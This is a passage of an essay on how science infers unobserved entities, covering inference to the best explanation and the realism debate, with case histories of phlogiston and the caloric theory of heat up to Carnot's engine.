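# The luminiferous ether, caloric and phlogiston: well-supported theoretical entities that turned out not to exist

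## How unobserved things are inferred from successful theories

Leading scientists once believed in phlogiston, caloric and the luminiferous ether, but their successors concluded that none of them exists. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning bodies and heated metals give off phlogiston. Many chemists and physicists around 1800 thought heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that is never created or destroyed. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in the luminiferous ether, a medium that fills all space. Hardly anyone claimed to have seen these things. People believed in them because theories that included them explained a great deal and made correct predictions, which is roughly why people today believe in electrons.

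Philosophers of science use the term "theoretical entity", or "posit", for something that nobody observes directly but that a theory includes because its existence would explain what people do observe. "Observe" here usually means perceive with the unaided senses under favourable conditions. By that standard, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* classes planets and platypuses as observable, and proteins and protons as unobservable. Scientists tend to count whatever their instruments detect as observable.

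A theoretical entity differs both from the phenomenon it explains and from the laws it supposedly obeys. J. J. Thomson's experiments on cathode rays, the beams that cross a nearly airless glass tube under high voltage, show the difference. The phenomenon was that the rays carried negative charge and bent in electric and magnetic fields. The laws were the known rules for how such fields push a moving charged body. The entity was the particle now called the electron, which Thomson inferred because the rays behaved as a stream of negatively charged particles would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) quotes him as saying he could "see no escape from the conclusion". When scientists abandon a theory, they generally still accept the phenomena and often the laws. The encyclopedia's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts the French physicist Pierre Duhem's 1906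 argument that later physicists tend to keep the part of a failed theory that represents experimental laws and drop the part about hidden causes.

Saying only that an entity exists explains nothing. In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Alan Musgrave imagines someone who believes in hobgoblins but has no view about what they do or are like. That belief could not explain even why a floor had been swept. Scientists therefore always posit an entity together with some description of it. They can be wrong because no such entity exists, or because it exists but they have misdescribed it.

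### Inference to the best explanation

The reasoning that leads from observations to an entity goes by the name of inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The usual household example comes from Bas van Fraassen, who is a critic of its use in science. Someone hears scratching in the wall and small feet at midnight, notices that the cheese keeps vanishing, and concludes that there is a mouse. With every premise written out, following Musgrave's scheme, the inference runs:

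1. If an explanation of some fact is the best one available, it is reasonable to believe it.
2. There is scratching in the wall and a patter at night, and the cheese has gone.
3. A mouse in the house would explain all this.
4. No available rival (knocking pipes plus a hungry housemate, say) explains it as well.
5. Therefore it is reasonable to believe that there is a mouse.

Many statements of the inference end with a stronger conclusion, "therefore there is a mouse". That would follow only if the best available explanation were always true, and it isn't. Musgrave's version concludes only that the belief is reasonable, which allows it to be false. A householder who later finds a squirrel was wrong about the mouse but reasonable to believe in it. By the same standard, a chemist in 1750 may have been reasonable to believe in phlogiston.

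Peter Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, lists scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity as qualities that make one explanation better than another, but admits that nobody has an uncontroversial analysis of the last two. He also separates likely explanations from "lovely" ones, which would give the most understanding if they were correct. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormative power" is very likely correct but gives almost no understanding. Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as their guide to likeliness, which leaves open whether it is a good guide.

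A second weakness is that the available explanations are only those somebody has thought of. If the true one is not among them, even the most careful ranking ends in a false belief. Van Fraassen called the result "the best of a bad lot". The danger is small with mice, because householders have a fair idea of what lives in walls, but nobody had a comparable list of what heat or light might be. John Stuart Mill pressed this point against the ether in 1867, when the wave theory of light was flourishing. He wrote that accounting for all the known phenomena was not enough, since there were "probably a thousand more" equally possible hypotheses that human minds were "unfitted to conceive". Timothy Lyons, in *Scientific Realism*, reads the passage as anticipating the present-day debate about unconceived alternatives, which are theories nobody has yet thought of that would fit the evidence equally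 well.

The rule can't be repaired by adding a hypothesis Hₙ₊₁, which states that candidates H₁ to Hₙ are all false. This ensures that something on the list is true, but Hₙ₊₁ makes no definite predictions, so it can't be ranked as an explanation. Lipton's remedy is to infer the best explanation only when it is also "sufficiently good", but there is no settled criterion for that. The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed a more cautious rule, which licenses only the conclusion that the best candidate is closer to the truth than the others considered. This rule avoids the objection, but by itself it never justifies concluding that the entity exists.

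### Three grades of success

People mean different things when they call a theory successful. The lowest grade of success is fitting known facts that were used to construct the theory. Musgrave gives a simple example. A scientist guesses that one quantity, P, depends linearly on another, Q, so that P = aQ + b, and takes two measurements, finding that P is 3 when Q is 0 and 10 when Q is 1. Hence b = 3 and a = 7, and the hypothesis is P = 7Q + 3. The formula gives both measurements correctly, but this is unimpressive because the scientist used them to construct it.

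A theory is better supported if a few assumptions explain facts that had seemed unconnected. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart put great weight on this kind of unification. Smart argued that if there were no electrons, it would be a coincidence on a cosmic scale that instruments as different as galvanometers (which register electric current) and cloud chambers (in which particles leave visible tracks) behave as if electrons existed. However, unification comes in degrees, and a theorist who already knows all the facts can sometimes design a theory to unify them.

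Novel prediction is the success that realists value most. Suppose the scientist with the straight line now sets Q to 2 and finds that P is 17, as the formula requires. The way the formula was constructed did not guarantee that result. The discovery of Neptune is a more impressive example. Uranus was straying from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravitation, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unknown eighth planet was responsible. Astronomers soon found it. By Musgrave's definition, a fact can be novel even if it has been known for centuries, so long as nobody used it to build the theory. Musgrave grants that a novel prediction can still come true by luck. Astronomers could check that Neptune existed by looking through a telescope, but nobody can check for a proton or an ether that way, so a run of novel predictions is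 close to the best evidence available for them.

### Reference and approximate truth

A term refers when it picks out a real thing, as "Neptune" does. "Phlogiston" fails to refer if no such substance exists. In between are terms whose users were partly mistaken, such as Niels Bohr's "electron", which Hilary Putnam discusses in *What Is "Realism"?* (1975). Nothing exactly fits Bohr's early description of the electron, since quantum mechanics has since assigned electrons properties that his theory left no room for. Yet there are particles with the right charge and mass, and their flow makes up the current in a wire. Putnam therefore gives Bohr the benefit of the doubt and takes him to have been talking about those particles, with some of their properties wrong. He does not extend the same charity to "phlogiston" or "ether". The difference is that present theory contains something that fills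 much of the role of Bohr's electron. Much of the later dispute is about how much of the role is enough, which is a matter of judgement.

One can refer to a thing and say only false things about it. Realists claim only that the best theories are approximately true, meaning close to true in the respects that matter, though false in detail. Musgrave gives the example of someone saying "It is four o'clock" at two minutes past four. The remark is false, but it implies that the time is four o'clock give or take five minutes, which is simply true.

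Attempts to define closeness to the truth formally have been less successful. Karl Popper proposed to compare theories by their true and false consequences, but in 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý proved that on Popper's definition a false theory can never be closer to the truth than another theory, which defeats the purpose of the definition. A common informal approach is to look for limiting cases. In Newton's mechanics the momentum of a body is mv, mass times velocity. In Einstein's it is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. As v becomes small compared with c, the square root approaches 1 and Einstein's formula approaches Newton's. Even at a tenth of the speed of light the two differ by only about half a per cent, so Newton's formula is approximately true in a definite sense. It is much less clear what it would mean for a theory to be approximately true if its central term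 refers to nothing, and philosophers disagree over whether that is possible.

### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realism is the view that successful, mature theories are approximately true, including what they imply about unobserved things. Realists hold that the world scientists study exists independently of anyone's mind, that claims about electrons or genes are literally true or false, and that scientists have good grounds for believing many of these claims. Putnam, following Richard Boyd, reduces realism's claim about science to two hypotheses that are testable in principle. The first is that the terms of a mature science typically refer to things that exist, and the second is that its laws are typically approximately true.

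Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for predicting and organising observations. In the older and stricter form of the view, a word like "electron" has no meaning beyond its link to something observable, such as a white streak in a cloud chamber. In van Fraassen's milder view, constructive empiricism, claims about electrons are literally true or false, but one should believe only what a theory implies about observable things. A pure instrumentalist who heard scratching and kept losing cheese would accept only that these events will continue as if there were a mouse. That would be perverse, because one can check for a mouse by setting a trap.

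The best-known argument for realism takes its name from Putnam's remark, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". As premises and conclusion:

1. Some theories about unobserved entities are strikingly successful, above all in novel prediction.
2. If such a theory is at least approximately true, and the entities exist, its success is what one would expect.
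3. If the theory were far from the truth, its success would be a miracle, that is, an enormous coincidence.
4. No other explanation of the success is as good.
5. Therefore it is reasonable to believe that the theory is at least approximately true and that the entities exist.

This argument is also an inference to the best explanation, but here the fact to be explained is the success of a theory rather than a noise in the wall or a bend in a ray. Critics have called the argument circular because anyone who distrusts this kind of inference in science has no reason to trust it in a philosophical argument about science.

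Van Fraassen also rejects premise 4. He argues that the success of surviving theories is unsurprising because scientists discard theories that fail, just as it is unsurprising that surviving species are well adapted. Musgrave answers that this explains why scientists hold successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds, still less why it later predicts things nobody had in mind when they chose it. His answer seems right, though limited.

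A different objection concerns base rates. Let b be the proportion of approximately true theories among all those that scientists might consider, and f the proportion of the remaining theories that succeed anyway. If every approximately true theory succeeds, the probability that a successful theory is approximately true is

b / (b + f(1 − b)).

With f at one in ten, the result is about 91 per cent if half of all candidate theories are approximately true, and about 9 per cent if only one in a hundred is. Nobody knows b. John Worrall, who defends a form of realism, replies that the argument was never meant as a calculation of this sort. Still, the formula shows that premise 3 has to put f very close to zero, and the history of science has some bearing on whether f is that low. Phlogiston, caloric and the ether are the standard candidates for success without truth. They figure in the pessimistic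 meta-induction, an argument associated above all with Larry Laudan, which holds that since many successful past theories were false, success gives little reason to believe present ones.

Even the conclusion that these things did not exist rests on theory rather than direct observation. Physicists judge the matter by later physics, and Putnam asks what other theory they could use but their own. This dependence is especially clear for the ether. Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity. Philosophers who defend the choice of Einstein's theory mostly appeal to its doing without an ether, so the rejection of the ether is itself an inference to the best explanation.

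Scientists have also doubted entities that later proved to be real. In the 1890s the eminent French chemist Marcelin Berthelot still opposed atoms, while many physicists took the ether for granted. Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a fluid, then helped to convince most of the doubters that atoms were real, at about the time that the ether began to lose support. Scientists of the 1890s had serious reasons for their views on both atoms and the ether, but could not tell which would last. People who reason today about unobserved things, including the goals and inner structure of AI systems not yet built, are in a similar position and must decide how much confidence to place in an entity because it would explain so much.

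## Phlogiston and the explanation of burning, about 1700 to the 1790s

Phlogiston began as one of a few ingredients that chemists supposed made up all bodies. The German chemist Johann Joachim Becher listed water and three "earths", one glass-forming, one inflammable and one mercurial. Around 1700 Georg Ernst Stahl, a professor of medicine at Halle, adopted the list and renamed the inflammable earth phlogiston. Most of his wider scheme won little support, as Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017) show in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*. Pierre-Joseph Macquer, who wrote the most influential textbook of the 1760s, returned to earth, air, fire and water as the basic elements but kept phlogiston.

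Chemists of the time called such an ingredient a "principle", meaning that it gave its own character to whatever contained it. Wood, oil and sulphur burned because they contained phlogiston, and burning was its escape. Metals contained it too and owed their malleability to it. When someone heated tin or lead in the open air for long enough, the phlogiston left and a dull powder remained, which chemists called a calx:

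metal → calx + phlogiston

Charcoal burns away almost to nothing, so it had to be very rich in phlogiston. Heating a calx with charcoal should therefore put back what the metal had lost, which is what a smelter does with ore:

calx + phlogiston (from charcoal) → metal

Stahl also knew that a flame in a closed vessel soon goes out. He thought that air could hold only so much phlogiston, and that plants removed it. Later chemists thought that animals also released phlogiston into the air when they breathed, so that a mouse in a sealed jar died for the same reason that a candle went out.

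In some experiments phlogiston seemed to pass visibly from one body to another. Melted tin forms a skin of ash, but Stahl reported that the ash turned back into tin if he stirred in a little tallow, pitch or oil. His most famous demonstration began with vitriolic acid (now called sulphuric acid), which does not burn. When he treated it with powdered charcoal, it yielded sulphur, which burns more readily than charcoal. Stahl's follower Johann Juncker thought it evident that the inflammable matter had moved from the charcoal into the sulphur. Blumenthal and Ladyman call this a rational reading, given what chemists then knew, but they point out that the evidence did not show what had moved. It also did not show the direction of movement, and chemists now think that the tallow and the charcoal removed oxygen from the ash and the acid.

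Some of the difficulties were old. Metals usually turn to calx without giving off light, which is odd if the escape of phlogiston causes both this change and flame. And the red calx of mercury turns back into mercury when heated without charcoal to supply phlogiston.

### Priestley's reduction of lead

Stahl could not isolate phlogiston. By the early 1780s, the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan believed that chemists were already collecting it as "inflammable air", the gas given off when iron dissolves in dilute acid, now called hydrogen. If Kirwan was right, this gas should turn a calx into metal, as charcoal does.

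Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman who had discovered several gases, described the test in *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783). He took red lead, a calx of lead, and first drove out whatever air it held. He set it inside a glass vessel of inflammable air standing over water, and heated it by focusing sunlight through a lens twelve inches across. The powder blackened and then ran as metallic lead, while the water climbed inside the vessel because the gas was disappearing. In the first trial 45 ounce measures of gas shrank to 5 (an ounce measure is the volume of an ounce of water), and in a more careful one 101 shrank to 2. The gas left over from the first trial seemed to be the same as the gas he had started with. Priestley concluded that the calx had absorbed inflammable air whole, and that this gas was phlogiston and nothing else.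 In his terms and in modern ones, the reaction is:

lead calx + phlogiston → lead

PbO + H₂ → Pb + H₂O

He repeated the trial with other gases and got no metal in carbon dioxide, nitrogen, oxygen or common air. He did get metal in ammonia, and he had already found that electric sparks turned ammonia largely into inflammable air. Calces of tin, bismuth, silver, copper and iron also gave metal in inflammable air, though those of zinc and arsenic did not. He estimated how much phlogiston each metal held, at about 100 ounce measures of gas for an ounce of lead and 377 for an ounce of tin. He was measuring a real quantity, the hydrogen needed to produce the metal, for which modern chemistry gives roughly 116 and 405.

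According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (Chang, 2010), Alan Musgrave treated this result as a successful prediction and the high point of the phlogiston programme. By Priestley's own account, however, he already knew that hot flint glass, which contains lead calx, blackened in inflammable air and absorbed it, and Antoine Lavoisier's arguments against phlogiston had nearly won him over. He wrote that he had "no fixed opinion" as the lead ran, and he thought it more likely that some other gas would be left behind. The result still counts as novel by Musgrave's definition, since Stahl had not used it to build his theory. But the success was fairly modest, because the step that made the prediction possible, identifying phlogiston with inflammable air, was recent, and Kirwan had argued for it partly from Priestley's earlier experiments.

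Priestley had missed the water produced in the experiment because the vessel already contained water. He also could not weigh what the calx had absorbed, because some of the calx was lost as smoke, though he did not doubt that the gas would add to its weight. Two years later he repeated the experiment over dry mercury, mostly with burnt iron in place of red lead, and reported the results in *Experiments and Observations Relating to Air and Water* (1785). Dew formed on the glass and ran down in drops, and to his surprise the iron had lost weight. In one trial it lost 1.5 grains and he collected 1.7 grains of water, which is almost exactly what 1.5 grains of oxygen would produce. Priestley admitted that he had been "too precipitate" in taking inflammable air for pure phlogiston. He still held that the iron must have regained its phlogiston from the gas, since it was perfect iron again.

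### Why a calx weighs more than its metal

The lost weight was the reverse of a weight gain that had puzzled chemists for much longer. They had known since the seventeenth century that at least some metals get heavier when they turn to calx, yet the calx should be lighter if calcination only removes something.

Stahl offered several explanations for the gain in weight, among them that a calx is denser than its metal. Robert Boyle already knew that it is less dense, and a change of density alone would not alter the weight. In 1764 the French chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston has levity, a natural tendency to rise, so that a body grows heavier by losing it. One critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation should have opposed him. Negative weight never had many supporters, but the German chemist Friedrich Gren was still defending it in the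 1790s. *Controversy and conversion* traces his dispute over it with Johann Friedrich Westrumb, who also believed in phlogiston, and Gren's eventual change of mind.

Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau proposed that phlogiston makes a metal lighter through buoyancy, though later writers often credit him, too, with the idea that it has negative weight. His *Dissertation sur le phlogistique* describes a balance with two 573-grain lead cubes in each pan. He slipped a 6-grain piece of cork between the cubes on one side. That side sank in air but rose under water, where he had to add 28 grains to restore the balance. Adding matter can therefore make a body lighter, provided that the matter is less dense than the surrounding fluid. If phlogiston were to air what cork is to water, a metal would weigh about a twentieth less in air than its calx.

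The argument is ingenious, but buoyancy is far too small an effect to explain the gain in weight. Air can lighten a body only by the weight of the air that the body displaces. Iron is about 6,500 times as dense as air, so buoyancy can reduce its weight by at most about one part in 6,500, whereas iron gains roughly a third of its weight when it burns.

Other phlogistonists conceded that a metal absorbs something from the air but maintained that it gives off phlogiston at the same time, a position Chang regards as far more reasonable. Kirwan thought that the absorbed matter was often "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide. However, chemists could extract fixed air only from calxes that contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791.

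### Lavoisier's weighings

Lavoisier used mercury calx, which had always been awkward for Stahl's theory. The calx forms and breaks up by heat alone, so he could run the change in both directions with only mercury and air in the vessel. In *Elements of Chemistry* (1789), he reports keeping four ounces of mercury close to boiling for twelve days beneath about 50 cubic inches of air. Red specks appeared on the second day. At the end he had 45 grains of red calx and between 42 and 43 cubic inches of air, in which a candle went out and animals suffocated.

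He then heated the 45 grains more strongly. They yielded 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned dazzlingly. Priestley called this gas "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with so little phlogiston that it could absorb a great deal, and Lavoisier called it oxygen. The calx had lost 3½ grains, and the gas weighed 3½ to 4 grains by Lavoisier's figure of about half a grain per cubic inch. When Lavoisier mixed the gas with the suffocating air from the first stage, he got ordinary air back. The change in weight was larger with iron. A hundred grains burned in oxygen became 135, and 70 cubic inches of the gas, or 35 grains, were used up.

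Phlogistonists could still claim that inflammable air came out of the metal. Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot glass tube and collected the same quantity of water at the far end. Then he put 274 grains of iron in the tube. This time 100 grains of water vanished, the iron gained 85 grains, and 15 grains of inflammable gas came off. If the gas had come out of the iron, as the phlogiston theory implied, the missing water was hard to explain. Lavoisier concluded that the water had split, with its oxygen joining the iron and its hydrogen escaping. He and Jean-Baptiste Meusnier also burned the two gases together and got water, again from 85 parts of oxygen to 15 of hydrogen by weight. Lavoisier believed these figures were accurate to within one part in two hundred. The modern values are about 89 and 11, but the argument does not depend on his figures being exact.

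On this account, Priestley's lead calx had given up oxygen rather than absorbed anything, and the oxygen had joined the hydrogen to make the water that Priestley overlooked.

Henry Cavendish had a different reading of the same facts. He had made water by exploding the two gases in 1781, before Lavoisier did, and in 1784 he suggested that inflammable air is water with added phlogiston and dephlogisticated air is water deprived of it. Let M be a metal, φ phlogiston, and W₁ and W₂ two quantities of water. Burning the gases together then gives

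(W₁ + φ) + (W₂ − φ) = W₁ + W₂,

which is simply water. Calcining a metal gives

M + (W₂ − φ) = (M − φ) + W₂,

so a calx is metal without its phlogiston, plus some water, and the water accounts for the extra weight. If phlogiston weighs next to nothing, a balance can't distinguish this scheme from Lavoisier's. Cavendish saw as much. He wrote, in a passage that Chang quotes, that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest". He stayed with phlogiston, and Priestley adopted his version.

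Lavoisier made serious mistakes of his own. He thought oxygen made acids acidic, and the name he gave it means "acid-former". He therefore expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, looked for one in 1777 and again in 1781–82, and failed to notice the water. He was also sure that muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid) would one day yield oxygen, and his table of elements includes the substance he expected to remain once the oxygen was removed. The acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine, as Humphry Davy later argued. Lavoisier also held that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, where it had been stored as caloric, but gunpowder burns with no oxygen gas around it.

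### Whether phlogiston predicted anything

Phlogiston has become a stock example of an empty explanation. In *Fake Causality* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, argues that chemists invoked phlogiston only after seeing a result, so the theory could explain any outcome. He also argues that people count the same evidence twice. They infer phlogiston from the heat and brightness of fire, then later remember phlogiston as the cause of the heat and credit the theory with predicting it. He proposes judging a theory by what it predicts in advance.

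Parts of the record support the view that chemists used phlogiston to explain known results rather than to predict new ones. Stahl's idea that air becomes full of phlogiston came after people had watched flames go out in closed vessels. Chemists also used phlogiston to explain colour, smell and taste, and they explained the weight of a calx in several incompatible ways. Before Priestley came upon dephlogisticated air, he already believed that common air contained some phlogiston, so he might have guessed that a purer air could exist, but he admitted that he "had no idea that such a composition was possible".

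Chemists did use the theory to make predictions. Kirwan identified phlogiston with inflammable air, which implied that the gas would turn a calx into metal, and it did so for one metal after another. Priestley also expected the metal to weigh more than the calx because it had absorbed the gas, but it weighed less. This failure shows that the theory did rule some results out. The charge that it ruled nothing out has more force against the version Priestley fell back on. Cavendish's version made definite predictions, but they were the same as Lavoisier's, so no experiment could favour it over Lavoisier's theory.

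Yudkowsky's remedy of demanding advance predictions would not have exposed the error in the summer of 1783 either, because phlogiston theory had correctly predicted that Priestley would get metallic lead by heating lead calx in hydrogen with a lens. The prediction came true because hydrogen and charcoal both remove oxygen from a calx. A chemist who knew that one of them worked, and thought it supplied phlogiston, had a fair chance of guessing right about the other. The theory correctly grouped the substances that turn a calx into metal but was wrong about what they do.

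### Chang's case that chemists dropped it too early

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues that the evidence of the 1780s did not decide between the two systems. Phlogiston theories had trouble with weight, Lavoisier's had trouble with acids and the source of heat, and chemists had no agreed way to compare these failures. Musgrave held that phlogiston theory stopped producing successful predictions after 1783 while Lavoisier's continued to. Chang replies that the leading examples of Lavoisier's successes, such as iron rusting under water and giving off hydrogen, follow equally from Cavendish's scheme. He also disputes the familiar story of a sudden, nearly unanimous conversion, listing more than twenty chemists and other men of science who resisted Lavoisier's system, stayed undecided or later turned against it. Priestley wrote in *Experiments and Observations Relating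 to the Principle of Acidity* (1788) that chemists now generally accepted that water was a compound, and then began to doubt it.

Chang goes further in his later book *Is Water H2O?* According to Chemistry World's review, he concludes that chemists rejected phlogiston prematurely and then in effect brought it back under other names. On this view, phlogiston kept track of something that Lavoisier's weighings left out. Fuels and metals hold chemical energy that ash and calces do not, and chemists now describe the change from calx to metal as a gain of electrons. According to *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015), Chang draws the general moral that science does better when it keeps several incompatible systems going in the same field. *Lost in innovation*, a 2023 forum post inspired by the book, claims that dropping phlogiston delayed the understanding of energy and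 electrons in chemistry by decades.

Chang finds Cavendish's version of the theory free of contradictions, but Blumenthal and Ladyman find numerous internal inconsistencies in it and in Priestley's. They conclude that every major phlogiston theory after 1766 either reached an impasse or had features that other phlogistonists could not accept. Klein (2014) adds a practical reason for the move to Lavoisier's system, that it made chemistry easier to teach and communicate. This helps to explain why chemists adopted the system, but has little bearing on whether phlogiston exists.

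The claim of a harmful delay is the weakest part of Chang's case. Chemists did reconsider phlogiston. Davy, who did as much as anyone to found electrochemistry, tried out several systems that revived it, and Chang himself cites evidence that chemists hoped or feared until at least 1810 that he would restore it. Nothing lasting came of these attempts. Chang's explanation is that chemists had come to think of compounds as built from parts whose weights add up, which left no place for phlogiston. His argument is stronger for 1784, when a chemist could keep phlogiston on Cavendish's terms without ignoring any experiment. But by then its defenders could no longer name a result that they could explain and Lavoisier could not, apart from those that depended on his mistakes about acids and heat, and chemists could correct those mistakes without bringing phlogiston back.

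## Caloric and the theory of heat, 1780s to the 1850s

Lavoisier removed phlogiston from chemistry but put another invisible substance, caloric, on his list of elements. He described it as a subtle, elastic fluid that slips between the particles of bodies and pushes them apart. It passed through the walls of every vessel, so nobody could contain it, and attempts to weigh it gave no clear result. Lavoisier called it "this substance, whatever it is" and allowed that its existence was hypothetical, but he found melting and boiling hard to understand without it.

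In a common version of the theory, which Fenby (1987) describes in *Heat*, the particles of caloric repelled one another but attracted the particles of ordinary matter. Caloric could move between bodies but could not be created or destroyed. These assumptions explained several effects of heat. According to the theory, a heated body expands because the caloric entering it pushes its particles apart. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones because caloric spreads out from where it is concentrated. A solid melts, and a liquid boils, when caloric's repulsion overcomes the attraction that holds the particles together.

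The theory also suited two discoveries that the Scottish chemist Joseph Black had made around 1760. The first was that different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by the same number of degrees. Black's *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* gives the example of water at 100 degrees mixed with an equal volume of mercury at 150. The mixture settles at 120 degrees, not at the midpoint of 125. The heat that leaves the mercury cools it by 30 degrees but warms the water by only 20, so mercury has a smaller capacity for heat, now called its specific heat. To a believer in caloric, this meant that mercury held less of the fluid than water did at the same temperature.

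Black's second discovery came from observing how slowly snow melts. If ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to become water, every thaw would bring a sudden flood. He put ice into an equal weight of water at 176 degrees Fahrenheit, and when the ice had melted, all the water was at the freezing point, 32 degrees. The warm water had cooled by 144 degrees, and the heat it gave up had melted the ice without warming it. Black called this hidden heat latent. His measurements of it average about 5.9 kilojoules per mole, compared with the modern value of 6.0. Both Black and Lavoisier thought the heat had combined with the ice, much as one chemical combines with another, and that freezing released it.

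William Irvine, Black's former assistant, thought instead that water merely had a larger capacity for heat than ice, so that melting was like widening a jar, which then takes more liquid to fill to the same level. His theory implied a definite temperature, absolute zero, at which bodies contain no heat. If ice holds nine-tenths as much heat per degree as water, the latent heat of about 140 degrees must be a tenth of the total heat in water at its freezing point, which puts absolute zero 1,400 degrees below freezing. Two chemists got values of about −1,400 and −1,500 degrees Fahrenheit from different substances, and one of them considered this strong evidence for the theory. The agreement was accidental, as the true figure is about −460.

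### The ice calorimeter

Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used latent heat to measure other quantities of heat. Their calorimeter, which they first used in the winter of 1782–83, had three chambers, one inside another. GUM's *Lavoisier Laplace calorimeter* describes a guinea pig in the innermost chamber, ice in the middle one and snow in the outer one. The snow absorbed heat from the room, so only the animal's heat melted the ice, and the weight of the meltwater showed how much heat the animal had given off. The method worked equally well with a hot object. A kilogram of iron cooling from 100 to 0 degrees Celsius melts about 134 grams of ice.

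The two men measured specific heats and the heat of chemical reactions in this way. They claimed that their specific heats were accurate to between one part in forty and one part in sixty, though they quoted some to six figures. They also tested Irvine's theory and got five conflicting estimates of absolute zero, but they conceded that small errors in the specific heats could explain the disagreement.

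None of this work required heat to be a fluid. Lavoisier and Laplace mentioned the rival view that heat is the imperceptible motion of a body's particles. Fenby points out that supporters of both views took the total quantity of heat to be conserved. In a calorimeter it very nearly is, because hardly any heat is converted into work or produced by it. Calorimeter experiments could therefore go on confirming indefinitely that heat is conserved, although in general it is not.

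### Laplace and the speed of sound

A sound wave is a series of compressions passing through the air, and it travels faster the more strongly air resists being squeezed. Newton calculated its speed as

v = √(p/ρ),

where p is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At 0 degrees Celsius this gives about 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 331. Newton knew of the discrepancy, and neither he nor his successors had explained it satisfactorily.

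In Newton's formula for the speed of sound, the air stays at the same temperature, so squeezing it by 1 per cent raises the pressure by 1 per cent. Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), pointed out that compression heats air, and that in a sound wave the heat has no time to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster.

To work out how much faster, let c_p be the heat that warms a quantity of air by one degree while it is free to expand, and c_v the heat that does so at fixed volume. The first is larger. Laplace's explanation was that only part of the caloric warms the expanding air, while the rest becomes latent and produces the expansion. The argument then runs as follows:

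1. Warm some air at 0 degrees by one degree at constant pressure. It takes in c_p of caloric and expands by 1/273 of its volume.
2. Squeeze it quickly back to its old volume. The latent caloric comes out and warms it further.
3. The air now has its old volume and c_p more caloric than at first. Its temperature must therefore have risen by c_p/c_v degrees in all, a ratio now written γ.
4. At a fixed volume, pressure rises by 1/273 for each degree. Squeezing the air by 1/273 has thus raised its pressure by γ/273, where Newton would have expected 1/273.

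Air is therefore γ times as stiff as Newton supposed, and the speed of sound is

v = √(γp/ρ).

MathPages' *The Speed of Sound* derives the same formula from modern physics and takes γ for air as 1.4. Multiplying 280 metres per second by the square root of 1.4, about 1.183, gives 331 metres per second, which agrees with the measured speed.

Laplace had no direct measurement of γ, so he relied on an experiment by François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard, who had cooled equal volumes of air at two pressures. The air at 1.36 times atmospheric pressure gave off 1.24 times as much heat as the other. Laplace assumed that the heat in a quantity of air at constant pressure is proportional to its volume, and calculated that γ was 0.36/0.24, or 1.5. For air at 6 degrees, this raised Newton's value for the speed of sound from 282 metres per second to about 346. Members of the French Academy had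 measured 337.

That agreement was partly luck. Air at 1.36 times the pressure really gives off about 1.36 times as much heat, and with that figure Laplace's method would have given a ratio of 1, and so no correction. But his formula did not depend on this calculation. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter soon measured γ more directly and got about 1.37. The historian of science William Whewell considered the problem of sound solved, because the corrected speed agreed closely with the best earlier experiments and more exact ones then confirmed it.

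This was a considerable success for the caloric theory, and a novel one in Musgrave's sense, since nobody had built the theory to fit the speed of sound. Physicists now say that the air warms because compressing it does work on it, not because it releases stored caloric. The formula is the same because, for the tiny changes in a sound wave, the work the air does in expanding almost exactly cancels the work of compressing it again. The realist philosopher Stathis Psillos and Chang have disputed whether Laplace's derivation needed caloric.

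### Carnot's perfect engine

The French engineer Sadi Carnot wanted to know how much work a given quantity of heat can do, and whether another substance might do better than steam. In *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824) he compared a heat engine to a waterfall. Caloric falls from the high temperature of the furnace to the low temperature of the condenser, and this fall produces the work. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains that heat in this comparison corresponds to the mass of a falling body, which is the same at the bottom as at the top.

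Carnot imagined a gas in a cylinder with a piston, a hot body, a cold body, and a cycle of four stages:

1. The gas touches the hot body and expands, taking in caloric without changing temperature.
2. With the hot body removed, the gas expands further and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The gas touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and gives up caloric without changing temperature.
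4. With the cold body removed, further compression warms the gas to its starting temperature.

At any given volume the gas is hotter while expanding than while being compressed, so it pushes harder and the cycle produces more work than it uses. Heat never passes between bodies at noticeably different temperatures, because that would waste some of the fall in temperature. The engine can therefore run backwards, using the same amount of work to carry the same amount of caloric from the cold body to the hot one.

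If a better engine could get more work from the same caloric between the same two temperatures, part of its work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the caloric to the furnace. The two engines could go on producing the surplus work for ever. Carnot ruled this out as perpetual motion, so no engine can do better than a reversible one, and all reversible engines do equally well, whatever substance they use. The most work obtainable from a given amount of heat therefore depends only on the two temperatures.

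The argument assumes that caloric is conserved, because otherwise running the engine backwards might not put everything back as it was. Carnot acknowledged this in a footnote, where he wrote that a body that returns to its original state must contain the same quantity of heat as before, and that to deny this "would be to overthrow the whole theory of heat". He added that the theory's main principles needed careful examination.

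Carnot had no general formula for the limit. The modern one gives the greatest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work as

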